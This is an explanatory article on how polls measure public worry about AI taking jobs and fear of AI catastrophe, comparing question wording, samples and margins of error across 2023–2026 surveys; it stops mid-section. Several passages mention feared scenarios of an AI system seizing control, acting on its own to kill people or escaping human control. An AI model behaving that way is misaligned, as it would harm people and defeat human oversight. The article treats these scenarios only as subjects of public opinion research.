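# Worry about AI taking jobs and fear of AI catastrophe: how common each is and who holds it

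## The two fears and how surveys measure them

Opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) have found many worries, including fake videos and the loss of privacy. Two that often appear in the same questionnaire are that AI will take people's jobs and that it will kill vast numbers of people or escape human control. Most research on public opinion of AI is recent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published from 2011 onwards, and more than half dated from 2023 or 2024. The United States was the setting for 28.3% of the studies, about three times the share of Germany, which came second.

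### Job-loss worry and catastrophic dread

Job-loss worry is concern that AI will reduce the number of jobs or eliminate one's own. Surveys need to ask about these separately because people answer them differently. The polling company YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, and 64% expected AI to decrease the total number of jobs in the country. Among those with jobs, 36% were very or somewhat concerned that they would lose their job, or some of their hours or pay, because of AI.

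Catastrophic dread is fear that AI will cause human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The term covers fear of any intensity, so it includes people who answer "somewhat concerned", which doesn't indicate clinical distress such as panic or lost sleep. People may fear what humans will do with AI or what AI will do on its own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, found that 52% of American adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. An extinction item is a question specifically about AI ending humanity or threatening its survival, so it is narrower than catastrophic dread as a whole.

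A person can have either fear, both, or neither. Take Ruth, a hypothetical 54-year-old payroll clerk. If she expects software to take over payroll within a few years but thinks extinction happens only in films, she worries only about job loss. If her pension starts next spring but she is convinced that companies are building machines they cannot control, she fears only catastrophe. She might have both fears, perhaps because she traces them to machines that outdo people at everything, or neither, if she thinks AI is a passing fashion. She could also expect AI to destroy millions of jobs but feel safe in her own. A pollster who asked about the national job market would then count her as worried, while one who asked about her own job would not.

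### Four things that polls call "fear"

Biały and colleagues complain that researchers use "perception", "attitude", "opinion" and "trust" interchangeably, although they mean different things. Headline writers use "fear" loosely too, applying it to survey answers about an emotion, a stated concern, a perceived likelihood or the salience of an issue. The same person can score high on one of these and low on another.

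Some surveys ask people how they feel about AI. In spring 2026, YouGov listed ten feelings about advances in AI and let people choose as many as they liked. People chose "scared" (23%) much less often than "cautious" (54%) or "concerned" (47%). The question covered AI in general, so those who chose "scared" may have been thinking of their jobs, extinction, or something else, such as children's homework.

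To measure stated concern, pollsters name an outcome and ask people to rate how concerned they are about it. YouGov asked the same 1,099 people how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, so about twice as many people expressed concern about extinction as said they were scared of AI. Like most questions of this type, this one doesn't show why people are concerned. A person may choose "very concerned" because she thinks extinction is probable, or because she thinks it would be dreadful however improbable.

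Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks an outcome is. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life...* (2026), a daily question from September, asked people to choose between "realistic" and "unrealistic". Questions about the total number of jobs usually measure perceived likelihood too. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether AI would lead to fewer job opportunities, more, or not much difference, and 70% of adults chose fewer. A retired engineer can make that forecast without worrying about it, which is one reason not to compare YouGov's 64% with its 36% as if the questions differed only in which jobs they asked about.

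People's concern about a risk can differ widely from how likely they think it is. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction and how likely they thought each was. The two measures were close for AI, with 46% at least somewhat concerned and 44% considering it at least somewhat likely. For an act of God, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely, but only 42% were concerned.

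Salience is how important a person considers an issue relative to others. A typical question would be "Which two issues matter most to you?" The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong a reading of that result, because a voter who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, may still care a good deal. The 6% also can't be assigned to either fear, since a voter who names AI may be thinking of her job rather than extinction.

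### How each fear entered polling

*Trend across time*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, traces American survey questions about workplace automation back to the 1950s. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation ran eight surveys with a question on whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. In *Automation in Everyday Life*, Smith and Anderson (2017) reported that Americans felt more worry than enthusiasm about automation.

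Survey questions about extinction are newer, but they also predate the publicity about AI in 2023. Monmouth University (2023) asked about both fears in a telephone poll of 805 American adults from 26 to 30 January 2023. Seventy-three percent thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 55% were very or somewhat worried that such machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". When Monmouth asked the same two questions in April 2015, 44% were worried about this threat.

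On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories raised both fears, asking "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not mention jobs. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

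Pollsters asked more questions about extinction in the weeks between. On 3 April YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI could cause human extinction, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. They had just answered a question about the proposed pause that quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had primed them. YouGov therefore asked 1,000 adult citizens again from 7 to 11 April. This time the pause question came later, and respondents could say that extinction by AI was impossible. The results were almost the same, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, ran a conceptual replication on 14 April. Few pollsters have kept asking in the same words, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*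 (2026) laments this scarcity.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a nearly complete list of the population, such as home addresses or telephone numbers, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. A probability panel is a group recruited this way and surveyed repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 Americans from such a panel in February and March 2026 and a similar number in June and July. An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, consists of people who signed themselves up, often after seeing an advertisement. Opt-in surveys are cheap and quick, and much of the polling on AI comes from them.

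Opt-in samples are also less accurate on average. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared three probability panels with three opt-in samples, using one questionnaire given to 29,937 adults in all in the summer of 2021. Measured against 28 benchmarks, many of them government statistics, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Opt-in results for young adults are especially suspect. According to Good Authority, a political science site, an Economist/YouGov poll in December 2023 found striking levels of Holocaust denial among Americans under 30, but Pew did not find the same with a probability sample a few months later.

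Weighting can partly correct an unrepresentative sample. If women make up 60% of a sample and 51% of the population, the pollster counts each woman's answers for less and each man's for more. This works only for traits that the pollster has measured and whose true share of the population is known. An expert interviewed in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *When to quote survey results* recalls a survey whose young men were unusually urban, white and educated because the company had recruited all of them through online gaming. Weighting by age and sex would not have corrected that. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. An online panel with too many frequent users could therefore overstate concern, and YouGov weights by traits such as age, education and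 past vote, but not by use of AI.

The margin of error describes the uncertainty that comes from surveying a sample instead of everyone. For a percentage near 50% in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 3.0 points for YouGov's 1,099 respondents in 2026. YouGov reports 3.8 points because uneven weights make the estimates less precise. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights when their average is one. YouGov's *s* was 0.809, so the factor is 1.29, and the sample is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 660 people. For the 283 respondents under 30, the same calculation gives a margin of roughly 7.5 points.

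The margin of error for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If each poll has a margin of 3.8 points, their results need to differ by about 5.4 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. This calculation doesn't account for bias from bad question wording or from the kind of people who join opt-in panels.

### Lists, open answers and regression coefficients

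A closed list limits people to answers the pollster thought of. Those answers are easy to count and compare, but only with others on the list. YouGov's 2026 survey asked about 15 possible harms from AI, using the same answer scale for each. The list included "the replacement of human jobs" but not extinction, which YouGov asked about separately seven questions later. An open-ended question lets people reply in their own words, so they can raise things the pollster never considered. But people mention only what comes to mind at that moment, and somebody has to sort the replies into categories afterwards. Pollsters can combine the methods, as YouGov did when it drew its nine causes of extinction partly from replies to an earlier open-ended question.

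Naming a danger can increase the concern people report. Early in the April 2023 poll, before any cause had come up, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the poll, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who is concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction.

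To find out who holds a fear, researchers often use regression, a method that relates an answer to several characteristics at once. If a study scores concern from 1 to 4 and reports a coefficient of −0.2 for each ten years of age, then of two people who match on everything else in the model, the one who is ten years older will score 0.2 lower on average. If younger adults also use AI more, comparing age groups without this matching mixes the effect of age with that of AI use. For yes-or-no answers, researchers usually report an odds ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means that the odds are 50% higher, not that the probability is 50 percentage points higher. In both cases, the characteristic predicts the answer but may not cause it.

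### Who commissioned the poll

AI companies and campaign groups both commission polls, and both have an interest in the results. A company may want to show that the public is calm or supports the rules the company favours, while a group that campaigns against AI development benefits from public fear. Even when the polling firm uses a sound sample and proper weights, the client can still choose the questions, their order and which results to announce.

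Complaints about slanted survey questions predate the current AI debate. *I Object, Your Honor* (2017), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accused Pew of leading respondents towards worry about automation, and cited an adage that pollsters can design questions to produce whatever finding a client wants. It also argued against rushing into a robot tax or a universal basic income. Slanted wording sometimes affects answers less than critics expect. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question on pausing AI development. Support for a pause was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the open letter's warning, and 60% with the warning and a rebuttal.

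The choice of question may matter more. That May, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*. A threat to humanity's future is a much vaguer idea than the end of the human race, which had concerned 46% in YouGov's polls a month earlier. The Center for AI Safety quoted the 61% in its press release as a sign of "growing public sentiment", though a single poll cannot show growth.

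A careful reader therefore looks for the sponsor's name, the full questionnaire and any omitted results. Monmouth paid for its own poll and published the wording of every AI question. Rethink Priorities states that no candidate or party committee funds it, which rules out one kind of interest but not others. YouGov's 2026 release lists 30 questions with their results and notes at the end that 55 more were not reported. The omission may be innocent, since firms often cover several subjects in one interview, but outsiders can't tell which questions came before those on AI.

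## Finding out what people are afraid of

People who tell a pollster that they worry about AI and work may be thinking of their own jobs, their children's first jobs or the national unemployment rate. Those who fear a catastrophe may picture a machine that nobody can switch off or a terrorist using a chatbot. Pollsters need to find out which worry a person has before they count it.

People may not have the same technology in mind. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February to say in a few words what type of AI came to mind first. Pew also removed the definition from its question on how much people have heard about AI. Until 2025, the question began by describing AI as learning human tasks such as recognising speech. Quinnipiac University did define AI in March 2026, and gave creating text and images and making decisions as examples. Someone who has just heard that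 definition could answer a question about danger quite differently from someone who is thinking of film robots.

### One's own job and everyone else's

Answers to Quinnipiac's March poll depended heavily on whose job the question was about. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 7% expected an increase and 18% expected little difference. The interviewers then asked the 800 respondents who had jobs how concerned they were that AI "may make your job obsolete". Ten percent were very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned, while 48% were not concerned at all. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a Brookings review of earlier surveys, also found more people worried about overall employment than about their own jobs.

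A likely explanation for the gap is that the question about job opportunities in general measures perceived likelihood, while the one about people's own jobs measures concern. Retired people and students answered only the first question, but they don't explain the gap, because among people with jobs, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities. "Obsolete" is also a strong word that leaves out people who expect to keep their jobs on shorter hours or lower pay, whom YouGov's question about people's own jobs included.

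The two answers are also compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten and created none, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and nine workers in ten would still have theirs. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people would rather predict a tougher market than imagine themselves losing out in it. She may be right, but the pollsters didn't ask how many jobs people expected to disappear, so the results can't confirm it. A pollster could test the idea by asking workers what percentage of today's jobs AI will eliminate within ten years, and how likely theirs is to be among them. Across a representative sample, the two averages should be about the same. If workers expected 30% of jobs to go but put their own risk at 10% on average, then as a group they would be either too optimistic about their own jobs or too pessimistic about jobs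 overall.

The choice of question also affects which groups look worried. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). But among those with jobs, 26% of Generation Z and 35% of boomers were concerned about their own. Each generation had roughly 200 working respondents, so the own-job figures each have a margin of error of about 9 points, and the reversal may be chance. The own-job question also left out young people still looking for their first job, who may have the most reason to worry.

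Other pollsters have asked about entry-level work directly. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) reports a British study for the Policy Institute at King's College London, with fieldwork from 16 to 29 April 2026. The study surveyed 2,000 members of the public and separate samples of young people, university students and employers. Six in ten of the public thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Nearly six in ten agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. People were less concerned about their own jobs, according to the university's announcement, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. That title suggests that some people who expect job losses also fear what would follow from them, which a question about employment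 alone wouldn't reveal.

Euronews (2026) reported that 68% of the students were concerned about job losses from AI and 60% expected a tougher job market when they graduated. The job a student worries about is usually one she doesn't have yet, so a question about her current job becoming obsolete would miss her main worry. Her parents may share that worry while feeling secure in their own jobs, so a pollster has to ask them about their children to capture it.

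Questions about a household cover several people's jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans that ended on 9 June 2026, 53% were worried that AI could put jobs in their household at risk, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. That is compatible with Quinnipiac's 30%. If three in ten workers worry about their own jobs and partners' worries are unrelated, 51% of couples in which both work (1 − 0.7²) would include at least one worried person.

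Pollsters must also distinguish losing a job from seeing it change. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 53% of Britons thought AI would change their job within five years, and 22% thought it would replace them. Across the 32 countries in the study, an average of 35% expected to be replaced. Questions about a whole country can also blur different worries, since someone who expects AI to leave plenty of badly paid work would worry about inequality but not about the number of jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about economic inequality as well as jobs in a 37-country Pew survey.

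### Extinction, loss of control and misuse

People who fear an AI catastrophe can disagree about both its cause and its outcome. People using AI to do harm or an AI system acting on its own could cause almost any catastrophic outcome. For example, a cult could use AI to design a virus that kills everyone, and an AI system could seize control of a country's computers without killing anyone.

People could also lose control of AI gradually, without any attack. Banks, courts and armies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because they are faster and cheaper, until people could no longer reclaim them. Someone who fears this might truthfully tell a pollster that she isn't worried about extinction.

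In a poll of Americans described in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 63% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. At least 10% therefore expected loss of control but not destruction. The question about control concerned machines outsmarting people, so it doesn't show how many expect a gradual handover. But 61% also thought it likely that AI would *never* surpass human intelligence. Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have called both outcomes likely. They may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible".

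When Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September 2026 to choose between two causes of "harm to humanity", 52% picked humans using AI and 33% picked autonomous AI agents. 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to hurt others.

The result shows which cause more people put first, but not how many fear either one. Someone terrified of both has to pick one, and so does someone who worries little about either, unless they object to the question. People can also choose human misuse and still be concerned about the danger to human survival. In the same poll, 73% had that concern and 52% chose misuse, so at least a quarter of adults must have done both.

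"Harm to humanity" is also vague about scale. Some of the 52% may have been thinking of engineered viruses, and others of fake videos and fraud, which aren't catastrophic in the sense used here. A pollster who wants to measure fear of misuse should name an outcome, such as the death of millions of people, and have respondents rate each cause separately before choosing between them.

### How people describe AI "taking control"

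In a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" (GZERO Media, 2026). The most common concerns included job displacement, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors. GZERO Media gave no percentage for the answers about AI taking control, so they show that the idea is familiar in many places but not how common it is.

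People who say AI "takes control" can mean different things. One might say "It takes control and gets rid of us", another "It takes control of everything and you can never speak to a human at the bank", and a third "It takes control of what people believe, because the government runs it". Only the first reply clearly describes a catastrophe. The second might be about bad customer service or about an early sign of the gradual handover described above, and the third is about misuse. A researcher who sorted all three under "loss of control" would overstate how common fear of catastrophe is. The researcher could ask a follow-up question, such as "How would that happen, and what would happen to people afterwards?" Two people should then sort the replies independently and compare their results.

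Taken literally, the phrase means that AI itself would cause the harm, but most of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about the people using it. The methods may explain some of the difference. People answering in their own words may easily think of a machine takeover because the story is vivid and familiar. When an interviewer offers human misuse as an alternative, they may decide that it troubles them more. The samples also differ. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Dahlkamp's (2026) article for the news site POLITICO, reports that the top concerns among Public First's US respondents were misinformation, deepfakes and job loss.

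YouGov also collected people's own words, using an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,200 British adults what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. People found AI useful for everyday work but worried a lot about trust, control and misuse. YouGov warns that the sample was not nationally representative, since participants had chosen to chat with an AI interviewer and those who most dislike AI probably stayed away. The question also steers people towards things that company leaders could change. Interviews like these are a good source of wording for a later survey, but not of percentages for the whole population.

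### Richer and poorer countries

In the Public First poll, people in richer countries were generally more pessimistic about AI. The United States and Canada had the widest margin of people who thought AI would make society worse over those who thought it would make it better, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic country, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism in developing countries to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunities, and reports that concern about white-collar and entry-level jobs is especially strong in richer countries.

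These rankings come from a question about AI's overall effect on society, so they don't show that Nigerians are less afraid of an AI takeover than Canadians. A Nigerian could expect AI to bring growth and still fear that humans will lose control of it. Income doesn't explain the whole pattern. Singapore is rich, yet Dahlkamp found a widespread and lasting belief there, as in India, that AI will be good for society.

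*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs. Concern was highest in the Philippines, which is not a rich country, but it was also above average in the United States. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes to AI, which the survey measured with questions on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. The rest was among people living in the same country, so knowing where someone lives would help very little in predicting their answer.

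Differences in experience with AI may explain some of the contrast between richer and poorer countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than those in advanced ones. The term "AI" may also mean different things in different places. Gallup plans to use its 2026 World Poll, in more than 140 countries, to check whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers and whether people who have never used AI can give meaningful ones.

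### Worry for society and worry for oneself

Public First also asked whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents themselves, for society and for the next generation. In the United States in 2026, 31% thought it would make things better for society and 40% thought it would make them worse, a net score of −9. The net score was −4 for the next generation and +5 for respondents themselves. Americans in Pew's February survey were also more pessimistic about society than about themselves. According to prorevnews' blog post *Polls* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31% expected one on themselves. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports that only 2.4% of participants in a study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, were more worried for themselves than for society.

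Part of the reason is that many people don't expect AI to affect them. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) reports that 40% of British adults expected no effect on themselves. Another 18% expected AI to make things worse for them, while 31% expected it to make things worse for society. These expectations can be reasonable. A retired bus driver has no job to lose, and a person can be sure that AI will hurt some people without expecting to be hurt.

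People also learn about their own jobs and other people's jobs in different ways. A plumber knows from experience what AI can do in plumbing, but he hears about the rest of the economy from the news, where redundancies make a better story than people keeping their jobs. Some people are probably also too optimistic about themselves. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster could ask about people who do the same work as the respondent. A translator who expects AI to replace most translators but not her may be too optimistic, or may have good reason to think her work is unusual. If she thinks translators' jobs are safe but accountants' jobs are not, she may know less about accountancy.

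Fear for oneself and fear for society are hard to separate when the danger is extinction, because it would kill everyone alive at the time. A woman who believes that AI will end humanity within ten years can't consistently think that society is in danger and she is not, unless she expects to die before then. The two fears can differ if the danger is further off. An 80-year-old who expects extinction in 2100 may fear for his grandchildren, or mind that there will be no later generations, without fearing for himself. They can also differ for catastrophes that leave survivors, and for a loss of control that some people might live through comfortably. A pollster who wants to know whether people fear for themselves therefore has to specify a time period or ask when they expect the catastrophe.

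Questions about job loss and extinction also differ in how many people would be harmed. A question about the respondent's own job is about harm to one person, while a question about extinction is about harm to everyone, including the respondent's family. If more people express concern about extinction, that may be because they are counting more victims. A question about jobs across the country is a closer match, although most workers could still escape harm.

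### Questions that would separate the fears

A pollster could distinguish most of these fears with seven questions. The open-ended question should come first so that the later ones don't suggest answers to it. The pollster should randomize the order of items within each list and offer "does not apply" to people without a job or children. Respondents should rate likelihood and worry separately, using the same two scales for jobs and catastrophe. The catastrophe items overlap, since extinction would also kill millions, so nobody should add up their percentages.

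1. "What, if anything, worries you most about AI? Please say what could happen, and to whom."
2. "How likely is it that AI will do each of these in the next ten years?" The list would be: eliminate your own job; make it hard for your children to find good work; eliminate half of entry-level office jobs; eliminate more jobs in this country than it creates.
3. "How worried are you about each of these?"
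4. "How likely is each of these in the next 50 years?" The list would be: people use AI to kill millions of others; an AI system kills millions of people without anyone telling it to; people gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back; AI causes human extinction.
5. "How worried are you about each of these?"
6. For those at all worried about extinction: "Which would be more likely to cause it: people using AI, AI acting on its own, or both equally?"
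7. For the same people: "If it happened, do you think it would be within your own lifetime?"

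## Estimating how many people hold each fear

In American polls from 2026, between 56% and 79% of respondents thought AI was bad for jobs overall, and between 27% and 73% saw a danger to humanity. Most of the spread comes from differences in what pollsters asked, so no single percentage can describe how common either fear is, and the figures only make sense when sorted by type of question.

### Estimates for jobs

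Roughly seven in ten American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June how AI would affect the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs, 5% expected more, 10% expected not much difference, and 14% were not sure. Pew varied whether "more jobs" or "fewer jobs" came first so that the order wouldn't favor either. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey with Bentley University in which 79% said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

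More people expect job losses within ten years than within 20, which seems odd. Some may think AI will destroy jobs first and create others later, but Pew's "not sure" option could also explain the difference. Among people who gave Pew one of the three definite answers, 83% (71 out of 86) expected fewer jobs.

Pew and Gallup both measured expectations of job loss but described them as worry. Gallup reported its 79% under the heading "Concern About AI Costing U.S. Jobs Rises". *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) introduced Pew's result with "Worry over job loss, too, is on the rise". Many of these people probably are worried, but neither pollster asked whether they were.

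In a June poll by the news site The Center Square, about 70% of registered voters said they were concerned about AI taking jobs, according to AM 1460 The Answer's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* (2026). The article doesn't make clear whose jobs they had in mind. Its chart is about "AI Replacing Workers", but its text refers to AI replacing "their jobs". Respondents probably meant workers in general, because the figures are much lower in polls that are clearly about people's own jobs.

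In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults how worried they were that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Ten percent were very worried and 29% at least somewhat worried. Thirty percent of these adults weren't working, so about 41% of those who were working were worried (29 out of 70). In March, 30% of workers told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about their jobs becoming obsolete. YouGov's figure for workers that spring was 36%, from a question that also covered hours and pay. A fair estimate is that three or four in ten American workers worry about their own jobs. Quinnipiac's figure is the lowest of the three, and its question left out shorter hours.

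Some questions about jobs in general produce figures well below Pew's. In Annenberg's June and July poll, 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on employment and jobs over ten years, while 23% chose "equal", meaning that good and bad effects would balance. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 63% expected fewer jobs and 12% expected no effect. The lowest figure is from an April Fox News poll, reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), in which 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the US and 21% thought it helped. Voters who think AI hasn't eliminated many jobs yet but soon will might not have chosen "hurts".

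### Estimates for catastrophe

The highest recent figure for fear of catastrophe comes from a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026. It found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Because the wording is "could potentially", people can be concerned without expecting AI to threaten human survival, let alone end it.

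A Public First poll for Politico measured perceived risk instead, surveying 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. The 63% in many headlines combines all three groups, and the first two total 37%.

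People who rate a risk as moderate haven't said how they feel about it, but two headlines described the rating as an emotion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) called it fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) called it terror. Questions about emotions get lower figures, even when they cover AI as a whole. Half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), and only 23% chose "scared" in YouGov's spring survey. Landymore also reports that 22% in the Politico poll saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% were in neither group, so the poll doesn't show that 37% of Americans feel safe.

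The figure is much lower when pollsters ask whether extinction is *likely*. In a poll of registered voters by The Argument that ended on 3 June, 27% thought it was.

Two other polls from September are harder to classify. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but "harm people" could mean anything from one death to extinction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. About eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers, and about eight in ten thought it should prioritise keeping AI under human control. These are opinions about policy, and someone who thinks a loss of control very unlikely can still want the government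 to prevent it.

### What people name without prompting

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It sorted the answers into categories using an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, and checked the results by hand. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI or robots. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). Answers that mentioned only technology in general went into a separate category, so the 9% may leave out a few people who were thinking of AI. In earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, about 7% of Americans and about 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI in response to a similar question.

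People choose AI more often when they see it on a list. In 2023, YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% picked AI. The share naming AI was eight points lower in Rethink Priorities' open-ended survey, even though nearly all of its respondents named three causes and most of YouGov's seem to have picked two. Naming more causes should have raised the share for each one, and climate change was indeed 20 points higher in the open-ended survey.

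Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons for the gap between 9% and 17%. People may not think of AI until a pollster mentions it, and then find the idea plausible, in which case 17% includes people who had no such fear until they read the list. Or they may think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until a list makes it an acceptable answer. That would make 9% too low. Embarrassment is the less likely reason because the survey was online, so respondents didn't have to give their answers to an interviewer.

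Respondents could also give only three answers, so someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity, but nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic 15% each, would have had no answer left for AI. The survey is more than two years old, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes rising concern after a week of warnings in September 2026. The 9% is best read as the share of Britons for whom AI was among the first three causes of extinction that came to mind in 2024.

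### How one belief can produce different answers

If many people think extinction from AI is possible but unlikely, that would explain much of the disagreement between these polls. Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

A woman who thinks there is a 15% chance of everyone dying could tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, call the risk moderate in Politico's poll, and tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. Asked by Rethink Priorities for three causes, she might write down war, climate change and disease. With the same estimate throughout, she would be part of the 73% and the 63% but not of the 27% or the 9%.

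People's estimates of small probabilities are rough, and many who answer "15%" may mean only "not very likely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The example applies equally to them.

| What the question measured | Result | Respondents | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation: fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 71% | 3,488 US adults | 22–28 June 2026 |
| Expectation: fewer US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 79% | US adults | 2026 |
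| Concern: AI replacing workers (AM 1460 The Answer) | about 70% | 2,225 US registered voters | June 2026 |
| Worry: own job or hours (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 29% of adults, about 41% of workers | 1,330 US adults | 17 February–20 March 2026 |
| Concern: threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University) | 73%, including 38% very concerned | US adults | September 2026 |
| Perceived risk: AI destroying humanity (The Express Tribune) | 63% at least moderate, 37% at least significant | 2,064 US adults | 13–15 September 2026 |
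| Perceived likelihood: extinction (The Argument) | 27% | 3,008 US registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 |
| Unprompted mention: causes of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 9% | 1,452 British adults | 31 July–2 August 2024 |

### Why one poll found 27% and another 73%

Sampling error is the easiest explanation to check when two polls differ. The Argument's poll put the figure at 27% of 3,008 voters, which gives a simple 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73/3,008), or about 1.6 percentage points.

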